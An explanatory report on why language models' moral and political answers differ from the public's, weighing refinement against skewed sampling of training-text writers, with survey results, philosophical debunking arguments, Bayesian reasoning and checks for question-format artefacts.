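# Moral refinement or skewed sampling: testing why a language model's moral views differ from the public's

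## How models' moral answers differ from the public's, and two ways to read the difference

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about abortion, religion, punishment and raising children, and their answers often differ from what most people in a given country think. When they differ, the models' answers are usually more secular and socially liberal. Some researchers and commentators regard these answers as an improvement on common opinion. Others think the models repeat the views of the people who write most online text, who are not a fair sample of the public.

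The World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981, includes the statement that men have more right to a job than women when work is scarce. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian newspaper article on chatbots' values, opens with this statement. In some of these countries most people agree with it. Suppose someone there puts it to a chatbot, which rejects it and explains that sex has no bearing on who deserves work. An observer who favours equality between the sexes may well call that moral progress. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes the general claim that a current model will almost certainly give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to any moral problem than most humans would. But a model that had merely absorbed the opinions of university graduates would probably reject the statement too, and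 just as confidently.

A model's divergence from a population is the gap between the model's answer to a moral question and that population's majority or average answer. Any measure of divergence must name the population, because the same answer can be close to one public's view and far from another's. Hemmadi, writing for the Canadian outlet The Logic, reports a comparison in which the same answers from frontier models matched those of Canadian respondents more often than those of Americans, most strongly on confidence in government, immigration and national pride.

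### Where a model's answers come from

A developer first collects training text, a very large body of writing mostly from the web. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions. During bulk training, it receives a stretch of the text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word the writer used more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network predicts human writing well and is called a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of an editorial on euthanasia, it continues roughly as such editorials do. The training procedure doesn't check whether the opinions in the text are right. Frequently expressed opinions become likely continuations, while the opinions of people who seldom write have little effect on the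 model's predictions.

Most people never use a base model, because the developer first tunes it in stages called post-training. Staff or contractors write example answers for the model to imitate, raters choose between competing answers and the training favours the kind they prefer, and some developers add written principles. Anthropic has taken principles for Claude from the UN's declaration of human rights. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz (2026) calls the declaration liberal by construction.

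A model's moral answers may come from the bulk text it was trained on or from later tuning. In two accounts, tuning moved models to the left, but the starting points differ. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, which describes work on older systems, reports that models trained only on internet text leaned towards the views of less educated, poorer or more conservative people, while models refined with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people. Minding the Campus' *How Did AI Get So Biased in Favor of the Left?* places base models slightly to the left already and the conversational versions further left.

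A model's writer profile describes the people who wrote its training text by education, age, sex, religion, country and similar traits, with each group weighted by how much text it supplies. The profile therefore leaves out people who never post and counts prolific bloggers many times over. Tunguz notes that English makes up 46 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and concludes that a base model imitates the voice of a college-educated American online. The college education is his inference, which language statistics alone cannot support.

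### What journalists and researchers found in 2026

The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 models for "AI models' values are very different from most people's", published on 25 June 2026. Researchers summarise the survey on a two-axis map that uses just ten of its more than 200 questions, as the software project *AI values* explains. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. In its standard form, it draws on the importance of God in a person's life, national pride, respect for authority, the acceptability of abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values. It draws on trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, happiness and the acceptability of homosexuality. Happiness and trust are not really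 moral opinions, so a model's place on the map is only a rough guide to its ethics.

Il Post reports that all the models except Talkie, whose training text ends before 1931, fell in the self-expression half. Most were also on the secular side. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond Sweden, the country at the far end of the self-expression axis. In many cases the models were more secular, and more concerned with civil rights and the environment, than the average respondent in any country surveyed. The writers' nationalities alone could not put a model past Sweden, because an average of national averages can't lie beyond the most extreme of them. If the writers do explain the difference, either they came disproportionately from certain groups within countries, such as graduates or the non-religious, or models tend to turn a majority view among the writers into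 a uniform answer.

Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the notable exception among current systems. It scored high on self-expression, but according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes The Economist at length, the chart places it below nearly every country on the secular axis. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were scattered. Tunguz observes that R1 was in almost the same position as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional–secular axis from R1. He attributes the gap to different post-training. This is plausible, but DeepSeek does not publish its training text, so outsiders cannot rule out that the text changed too.

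The Economist also gave the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and placed them by a method adapted from the political scientist Lee Drutman. Why Evolution Is True notes that all of them stood much closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model. Grok was centrist on economics and as socially liberal as the rest, although it looks traditional on the other map. The two sets of questions cover different things, and a model has no single position that both would show. The models agreed on same-sex marriage but split on whether very rich people usually deserve their success: Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed outright.

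The Washington Post separately tested six models on American political questions designed by researchers. It switched off personalisation and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the share of answers in each category, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the exact model versions.

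| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's 3 per cent was a single answer, so each model faced about thirty questions, and one answer changes a model's share by about three points. Arya is an unusual model to include, since the right-wing platform Gab advertises it as built on Christian values and conservative principles. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six, but they differed in how often they gave both sides. Gemini did so in nearly every answer, while Grok did so less often than Claude or Arya and only spread its one-sided answers across left and right.

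A left-only answer also doesn't always diverge from public opinion. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Under the Post's scheme, "no" is the left-leaning answer, but most Republicans would also say no, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model that answers "no" therefore agrees with the public. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did diverge from the public when they argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

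The LessWrong post also reports a rerun of the test on two models. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar to the Post's. Without them, and with only the questions that really divide the two parties, GPT-5.5's left-only share dropped to 15.8 per cent and Claude's to zero. A stricter scoring of each answer's overall position still placed 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, most of them moderately so, compared with 15.8 per cent of Claude's. Other language models did the scoring in the rerun, with human checks on samples, and they may share the lean they were judging. Even so, the fall in GPT-5.5's left-only share from 80 per cent to 15.8 is large enough to make the Post's percentages poor estimates of how one-sided a model is in ordinary use.

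Other methods produce different rankings. In a study that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, respondents from both American parties rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, and on average people could not tell DeepSeek's models from neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code, so the share could still be high among responses to political questions.

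The direction of models' political lean is more consistent than its size. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 15 of 16 leading models stayed on the left of a political test through dozens of runs, and that reordering and rewording made little difference. Popular chatbots scored as centrist or left of centre on a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds American values in Chinese models too, so the pattern is not limited to American products.

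### Refinement or skew

Refinement is a change in a moral view that comes from better information, more impartiality, more consistency or better reasons. Someone who reads the difference this way can argue that a model's training text holds more evidence about women's work, or the effects of punishment, than any voter has read, and that the model has no job to protect and no relatives to favour. Hagendorff (2025) defends the models' progressive lean on other grounds. Developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, he argues, and those aims include a concern for avoiding harm, inclusion, fairness and factual truth that agrees with progressive moral thinking, so researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the aims themselves. If he is right about the overlap, the lean follows from the aims developers chose. A critic who ranks piety or loyalty to country higher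 will say that those aims favour one side, so anyone who calls the lean refinement still has to show that the aims were a good choice.

The skew explanation holds that a model's moral answers differ from the public's because the people who write its training text differ from the population. Minding the Campus quotes a short version from the commentator Richard Hanania, "liberals read, conservatives watch TV", which implies that liberals also produce more text. Suppose 30 per cent of adults are graduates, and 65 per cent of graduates accept a moral view that only 35 per cent of other adults accept. Then 44 per cent of all adults accept it (0.30 × 65 + 0.70 × 35), and the majority rejects it. If graduates write 80 per cent of the text, the view has 59 per cent support in the text (0.80 × 65 + 0.20 × 35). A model that gives the more common answer in its training text would then contradict the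 public, without anyone's views having improved. Real models also go through post-training, and *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) lists both the training text and the later tuning among four possible causes of the liberal lean it reports in seven models.

A view that reaches the model this way can easily look like progress. Educated writers argue for their opinions at length, cite studies and answer objections, while the opposite opinion may appear in the text mostly as a slogan or as something to rebut. The model then reproduces the graduates' view along with their reasons, and people look for well-stated reasons when they judge whether a view is an improvement. The people judging are often graduates too. Their judgment also depends a good deal on their politics, since progressives are readier than conservatives to speak of moral progress at all and to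 see it in recent changes, as Hedoin observes in *"Demoralization" and Moral Progress*.

The newsletter Capital Gains describes the same effect in older media. Early internet users who read Wired in the late 1990s got the impression that clever people were vaguely libertarian and optimistic about technology. People who could afford a radio in the mid-1920s heard that President Coolidge was running the economy well. Users of each new medium heard mainly from its early adopters, and could mistake that group's opinions for what every sensible person thought. Educated opinion also changes. In the 1910s and 1920s, many British and American scientists and reformers considered eugenics an enlightened cause, and few of their successors do. But graduates may also hold a view because they know more, so its popularity among them cannot settle whether it is right.

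An evaluator who wants to separate refinement from skew would first write down what each predicts, then check that the divergence is real and find the training stage that produces it. The evaluator would next ask who wrote the training data, how large a divergence the writers' views alone would predict, and whether their knowledge or their social group explains those views. The remaining steps would be to make comparisons across cultures and languages, and then to look for positive signs of refinement in the model's reasons.

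## Stating the rival explanations so that a test can separate them

The people who wrote a language model's training text may have refined common moral opinion before the model learned from them, or the model may have improved on their views. Together with skewed sampling, these possibilities give an evaluator three hypotheses to compare. The hypotheses apply to one question, or one family of questions, at a time, because a model could have learned solid knowledge about prisons and merely fashionable opinions about marriage from the same people.

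Suppose a model rejects smacking children in a country where most people accept it. If the explanation is pure skew, the model rejects smacking because the people who wrote its training text do, and they do only because people in their circles disapprove of it. If it is inherited refinement, the model still copied the writers, but they reached their view by reading about the effects on children or by asking whether they would let anyone treat an adult that way. If it is own refinement, the writers were divided or in favour, and the model reached its answer by combining evidence and principles that few or none of them had put together.

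| Hypothesis | Direction | Size | Across cultures and languages | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure skew | Towards the writers' view on every question, even where it is conservative or self-serving | The gap between writers and public, or a steady multiple of it | Varies with the writers of each language | The writers' usual arguments, whether or not they hold up |
| Inherited refinement | Towards the writers' view, mainly where they know more or are more impartial | As for pure skew | Varies less where writers share the same evidence | The writers' arguments, with facts that hold up |
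| Own refinement | Away from the writers' view where it rests on error or self-interest | More, or less, than the writers' views can account for | Similar wherever the model has the same information | Some arguments that writers seldom make, and that affect the answer |

The size of the divergence cannot separate pure skew from inherited refinement, because in both cases the model only copies its writers' views. The predicted divergence is how far the model's answers would differ from the public's views if those answers matched the writers' average view. The residual is the observed divergence minus the predicted one. Suppose 35 per cent of the public reject smacking, 55 per cent of the writers do, and the model rejects it in 90 per cent of its answers. The predicted divergence is then 20 points, the observed divergence 55 and the residual 35. Own refinement would explain the residual, but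 so would a tendency to give the writers' majority view almost every time, even when the majority is narrow.

Agreement across languages is weaker evidence of moral refinement than it looks, because skewed sampling could produce it too. A model that answers in Swahili may rely mostly on what it learned from English text, and graduates in Nairobi and Stockholm may have read the same books. Differences between languages are more informative. If the model's verdict on smacking follows the majority view among the writers of each language, its own refinement can hardly be the reason.

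### What would count as refinement

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that anyone who claims moral progress has to say what the criteria are and whether anything has met them. People who think there are no moral standards cannot supply such criteria, but they can still recognise refinement in the sense used here, since they can check whether someone changed a view after correcting a factual mistake.

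Three philosophers supply most of the criteria. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), analysed right and wrong in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what an act is like for everyone it affects, has no stake in the outcome, feels no partisan passion and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. John Rawls set a less demanding standard in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His considered judgments are those people make when their sense of justice is likely to work well, so he excluded judgments they make hesitantly, when frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain. Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for people is what they would want for their actual selves if they had full, vivid information and reasoned without error. His account of moral rightness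 in *Moral Realism*, published the same year, gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

An evaluator can measure how well informed the model or the writers are without deciding who is right about smacking. The evaluator tests them on facts that matter to the dispute, corrects any false belief and sees whether the moral answer changes. People from both sides should help choose the facts, because a list that covered only the harms of smacking would favour one side. Consistency is also easy to measure, by putting the same case in different words, or by asking about a principle and later about a case that falls under it. But consistency proves little on its own, since someone can be consistently racist.

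Impartiality is harder to test. Swapping the names, sexes or political parties in a story shows whether the verdict depends on them, but the swap is a fair test only if both sides agree that the feature is irrelevant. Swapping a compatriot for a foreigner would count against people who believe they owe more to their own country, which is part of what the sides dispute. Rawls's conditions transfer badly to a model because he had in mind a person whose sense of justice could be distorted by fear or the prospect of gain. A model may have no fears and nothing to gain, but the same is true of a thermostat. His conditions are more useful for judging the writers, because survey data can show whether they profit from the policies they favour. Firth's condition of vivid imagination is also hard to test, because a model can describe a child's distress fluently whether or not it does anything like imagining.

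Some measures assume that moral change over time is refinement. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and placed every model on 19 dimensions of value. In one task, an AI system sees the values of successive centuries and scores higher the closer it comes to those of later centuries, with extra weight for the more distant future. The task therefore counts the values of the twenty-first century as progress by definition. The measure also depends on who wrote the surviving texts. By Qiu and colleagues' figures, a collection of legal documents that begins in 1710 supplies about 69 per cent of all the characters in the texts. They link a steep fall in religious content after the seventeenth century to the Enlightenment, but it could also reflect the larger share of legal documents, which mention God less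 than sermons do.

A shift toward more liberal views is not a reliable criterion either. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* discusses the norm against unmarried women having children. In an unjust society where poor unmarried mothers get little support, keeping this norm might turn out to be better in the long term, even though dropping it looks like progress. An evaluator who scored every abandoned prohibition as an improvement would miss this possibility.

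### The skew explanation as a debunking argument

The skew explanation is what philosophers call a debunking argument, which explains why someone holds a belief in a way that gives no support to its truth. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family, worried about convictions that people owe to their upbringing, and found the same problem in his education. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, and later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, quotes his remark that having studied at Oxford is "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

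Vavova defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that has influenced the belief but does not bear on its truth. The posting habits of graduates fit this definition because they affect what a model answers about smacking but have no bearing on whether smacking is wrong. She adds that an irrelevant influence may be harmless, and almost every belief has some in its history.

A cause can also be a good reason. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. Education may work in this way. If a psychology course taught a writer what smacking does to children, the course explains her opinion and supports it. If it only introduced her to people who disapprove of smacking, it explains her opinion and no more. Inherited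 refinement requires the first kind of history, and pure skew the second. (There is also the possibility that education changed nobody's mind and merely attracted people who already disapproved.)

Defenders of a model's answer can reply that it may be correct even if the model learned it from a lopsided sample. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief could simply count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own error. For example, someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt that belief.

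Vavova's main example is an experiment on pet therapy. Subjects watch a short video, then read data on whether animals help chronically ill elderly patients, and come away convinced that they do. The experimenters later reveal that subliminal cues in the video primed half of the subjects to read the data in a particular way. A subject cannot reply that pet therapy works and so the cues must not have misled her, because that reply assumes the belief in doubt. Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

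Under this rule, a model's admirer cannot use the most natural defence, which is that the writers were a good sample because the model is right about smacking or because its arguments are convincing. Those arguments came from the same writers. The admirer needs separate evidence about the writers, for instance that they do better than other people on factual questions about child development. Without any such difference, the admirer is in Cohen's position. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, so when their students reached opposite views, he had reason to think that the error might be his. Someone who thinks frequent writers and everyone else are equally good moral judges should likewise lose confidence in what the writers believe.

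A critic also can't dismiss a model's answer only because nobody has shown that its writers are reliable. That would apply a stricter rule, under which people must doubt any belief unless they have independent reason to think themselves reliable. Vavova rejects this rule because it leads to a very general scepticism. The public's answer would fail it as well, since most people also got their views on smacking from the people around them.

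Vavova reports White's view that irrelevant influences on a belief are worrying only because they point to disagreement. If he is right, the skew explanation adds little, since an evaluator already knew that the model and the public disagree. Vavova answers that the worry is about how a belief came about, so it can arise even where everyone agrees, as they might if a dictator had brainwashed the whole population. Her view suits models better, because a model and the public can take an opinion from the same newspapers, and their agreement is then no sign that the opinion is sound.

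Dworkin's reply is partly right, because the case against smacking would be as strong as before if pure skew turned out to explain a model's view of it. But the model's answer would no longer support that case, since the model would have given the same answer whatever the truth was. Often the evidence will be less clear. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning of an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry without justifying giving up the belief, and argues that the worry can still be a practical reason to act. For someone who relies on a model's moral answers, the obvious action is to find out more about where they came from.

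### Whether the long liberal trend answers the argument

A more ambitious reply is that culture shapes moral beliefs, but some cultures are reliable guides. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, compares the wrongness of slavery with the age of the Earth. He knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, although he has never seen the evidence and could not explain how the figure was calculated. Trusting experts would have misled him in most past societies, but it works in his own because modern science is a reliable process. By the same reasoning, a model that merely copied the moral views of the people who wrote its training text could be a good guide to morals if those views came from a reliable process.

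Huemer's evidence is historical. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Attitudes to torture, conquest and votes for women have also become more liberal. Huemer argues that genes change too slowly to explain this, and that chance cannot explain why so many changes fit a single outlook, continue for centuries and reach nearly every society. He proposes instead that liberal values are correct and that people gradually discover this. In his account, a few people at any time have slightly more accurate moral views than their neighbours. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once people had accepted religious toleration, others could extend it to atheists.

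Convergence has other possible causes. A character in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) points out that a dozen civilisations have converged on wearing ties, as mock proof that ties are objectively the correct fashion. Customs can spread because powerful countries have them. According to Arvan's *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021), Nathan Cofnas attributes the liberal trend to self-interest and its long-term effects, which he thinks do not track moral truth. Arvan disputes that this debunks moral progress. People's wish to be consistent could also cause convergence, and that would count as refinement even if there were no moral truths.

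Huemer's assumption about writers is the important part of his argument for language models. He argues that reformers are more likely than other people to be authors, professors or leaders, because intelligent and reflective people are more likely both to see through their society's errors and to enter those careers. A talented writer who wants more tolerance of homosexuality will therefore have more influence than a steelworker who wants attitudes to stay as they are. Someone who favours the skew explanation can accept all of this and conclude instead that public opinion drifts towards whatever writers believe, right or wrong, because writers have more influence. The drift is evidence of moral truth only if writers are also better judges of morality, and the drift cannot show that they are.

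Huemer's own quotations make that doubtful as a general rule. To show how shocking past opinion was, he cites Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Zola praising war and Aristotle on hunting for slaves. All four were gifted writers, so writing talent evidently doesn't guarantee liberal views. Writers may have learned better since then, but the group of people who write has also changed. For most of history, few women and hardly any enslaved people could publish, and the written record probably became more hostile to slavery partly because people who had suffered it began to contribute. That would be a selection effect, but one an impartial person would favor, because it brought in the people with most at stake.

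The selection of writers cannot explain all of the evidence. Murder rates and laws are not opinions in books, so a lopsided written record could not have created those trends, although influential writers could still have helped to cause them. Huemer also observes that belief in moral equality runs against the biases expected from culture or evolution, such as favouring one's own group. This suggests looking at cases where a view goes against its holder's interests. Group interest can explain why a pamphleteer, whose work depends on a free press, demands one, but it is a poor explanation of why a plantation owner calls for abolition at the expense of his own income.

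Even if the historical argument succeeds completely, it does not show that the models are right where they differ from the public. The argument is strongest on slavery and torture for confession, where models and most publics already agree. The liberalism that Huemer defends is also much broader than the kind that opinion surveys record. It means accepting people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion, and he considers nearly every ethicist today a liberal in this sense. Opponents and defenders of legal abortion both appeal to equality and dignity, so an evaluator cannot use the trend toward liberalism to decide which of them is right.

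### How far a result should move an evaluator

The dispute over the liberal trend is partly about how surprising the trend would be if liberal values had no special claim to truth. A likelihood ratio quantifies this kind of question by dividing the probability of a result under one explanation by its probability under the other. An evaluator can then multiply the odds they held before the result by this ratio to get the odds afterwards.

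Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds between refinement and skew, then asks the model about smacking. (The figures are invented.) The evaluator judges that a liberal answer has a probability of 0.95 if the model's views are refined and 0.90 if they are skewed, because the writers lean that way. If the model gives the liberal answer, the ratio of these probabilities is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the probability of refinement rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

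Answers to more questions of the same sort would not be independent evidence, since one general leaning in the training text could produce a hundred liberal answers. If the answers were independent, 26 liberal ones would raise the probability of refinement to 80 per cent, and a hundred would raise it above 99. Even then, the result would be very sensitive to the evaluator's guesses. If the evaluator put the probability of a liberal answer under skew at 0.96 instead of 0.90, the same hundred answers would lower the probability of refinement to 26 per cent.

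A discriminating item is a question on which the two explanations predict different answers. Finding real ones takes data on what the writers believe, so the example here is imaginary. Suppose most graduates think that employers may demand a degree for jobs that do not need one. Graduates gain from this practice, so impartiality gives a reason to discount their opinion. A model that simply held its writers' view would defend the practice, while one that had refined that view might well object. Suppose an evaluator puts the probability of an objection at 0.60 under refinement and 0.15 under skew, so an objection is four times as likely under refinement. If the evaluator starts at even odds, an objection raises the probability of refinement to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15), or 80 per cent, and a defence lowers it to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.85), or 32 per cent. An evaluator who gave refinement only a 20 per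 cent chance beforehand would reach 50 per cent after an objection.

The degree question tests own refinement against pure skew. It cannot separate pure skew from inherited refinement, because a model that copies its writers will produce answers that defend the practice under both explanations, so the ratio is 1. Separating them requires evidence about the writers, such as whether graduates who know a lot about hiring think differently from graduates who know little.

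The figure of 80 per cent also holds only if refinement and skew are the only possible explanations. A developer might have tuned the model to object to unfair hiring, which would make an objection very likely, say 0.90, whatever the writers thought. If the evaluator had begun with equal odds on all three explanations, the probability of refinement after the same objection would be 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.90), or 36 per cent, and tuning by the developer would be the most likely explanation, at 55 per cent.

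## Checking that the divergence is real and finding the training stage it comes from

A model often changes its answer when the question looks slightly different, so an evaluator who works out odds from that answer may get them wrong. Before testing any explanation of a divergence, the evaluator should check that it persists when the question's format changes, compare the full spread of the model's answers with the public's, and find the training stage at which the divergence appears.

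### Artefacts of the question format

Researchers usually measure a model's opinion by giving it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it assigns to each answer letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) applied this method to 43 models, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions cover facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. All the models showed a marked bias towards the letter A, and the bias was strongest in small models. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seem to represent a population with far too many women.

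Averaging each model's answers over many different orders of the options cancelled out the preference for A. Base models' answers then came close to an even split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer no. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

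A model that answers at random can seem to agree with a social group. Suppose younger people split 50–50 on a question and older people split 80–20. Such a model will match the younger people perfectly without having any view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to resemble whichever groups gave the most evenly divided answers in several opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey. An evaluator should therefore also compare random answers with each group's, and claim that a model resembles a group only if its answers are closer to the group's than random answers are.

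The order of the answer options still matters in later work. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same scale. A trivial change of format could therefore move a model further than a typical country lies from the average.

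The usual remedy is to run the test with the response scale in both orders and average the results. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does this with a standard questionnaire on moral values, but doesn't claim that the average is closer to the truth than either run. Averaging only stops the result from depending on the scale's direction.

Forcing a model to choose creates a different problem. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the studies used instructions meant to make the model pick an answer. When Röttger and colleagues left such instructions out, all ten models they tested frequently failed to choose, and four never chose at all. Of the 100 such responses they read, 95 stressed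 that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides. Their most forceful prompt said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't pick an option. A choice made under that sort of pressure is poor evidence of what the model tells people who ask normally.

Leaving out a neutral option can even make a model appear to have a moral view. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues also found that it favoured some of 11 countries over others when they used a four-point scale. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, because it may have learned that neutrality is the safe answer. But an evaluator who had only the four-point result would have tried to explain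 a preference that disappears when a neutral option is added.

Small changes of wording can reverse an answer too. Röttger and colleagues asked about the same 62 propositions using ten versions of the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". It reversed its answer like this on 23 propositions, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. Each model's overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. But both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of the direction of the models' lean than of its size, at least when the prompt forced a choice.

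Newer models still have these problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials, partly by asking both whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it. As an invented example, suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve of smacking?" 90 per cent of the time and yes to "Do you oppose smacking?" 70 per cent of the time. It then sides with smacking in 90 per cent of its answers to the first question and 30 per cent to the second. Its stance is the sum of these shares minus one, 0.90 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its pull towards the word "yes" is the difference, 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. An evaluator who asked only about approval would have mistaken the model's slight support for smacking for strong support.

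All 23 model configurations that Huang tested had at least one bias of this general kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a combined pull of 0.91 out of 1 towards the word "no" and the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased when the question alternated between approving and opposing. Its pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict showed up only after Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters.

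The simplest way round this is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record which side the answer takes. When Huang did this, two families of judge models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers both scored, and the results were close to those from a separate set of graded ratings. Free-form answers are also closer to what users see.

A model can have stable leanings even if its answers shift with the format of the question. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and whether models shift more is unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording had a moderate effect on the values that models claimed to hold, but very little on their choices in concrete situations. Some gaps between models and the public also persist when the format changes. In *From Simulated Citizens to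 Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the OpenAI model GPT-6-sol played members of the public, and its answers differed from those of real respondents by an average of 29 points with a forced choice, 31 with the original questionnaire and 33 with the options shuffled. Each average covers only seven questions, and the model was playing a part rather than giving its default answers. Still, the gap barely changed across the three formats, so no single format can be responsible for it.

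### Comparing full distributions of answers

A divergence can pass all these checks and still mislead an evaluator who compares a model's usual answer with a public average. Suppose 55 to 70 per cent of people in each of ten countries accept some view. A model that always accepts it scores 100 per cent, higher than any of the countries, even though its answer matches the majority view in all ten.

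In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used a measure that takes the whole spread of answers into account. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into another. Moving everyone by one option counts as 1, and moving a tenth of them by one option counts as 0.1. For each question, they divided the distance by its largest possible value (the number of options minus one) and subtracted the result from 1. They then averaged over all the questions, so two groups with identical answers score 1.

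A question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", might divide the public 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. To match a model that always strongly agrees, 30 per cent of the public would have to move one step, 20 per cent two steps and 10 per cent three. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For a model that answers at random, the distance is 0.5 and the score is 0.83, which is higher than the score of the model that always gives the public's most common answer. The score alone therefore can't establish whether a model has opinions or whether they are unusual.

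Real models give such uniform answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. It approved of Joe Biden at about that rate, although many Democrats did not approve of him. When they compared the model's answers with the most common answers in each political group, instead of the full spread, it came close to liberals and moderates. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 98.8 per cent of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens placed the same housing policy among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 per cent of the people surveyed.

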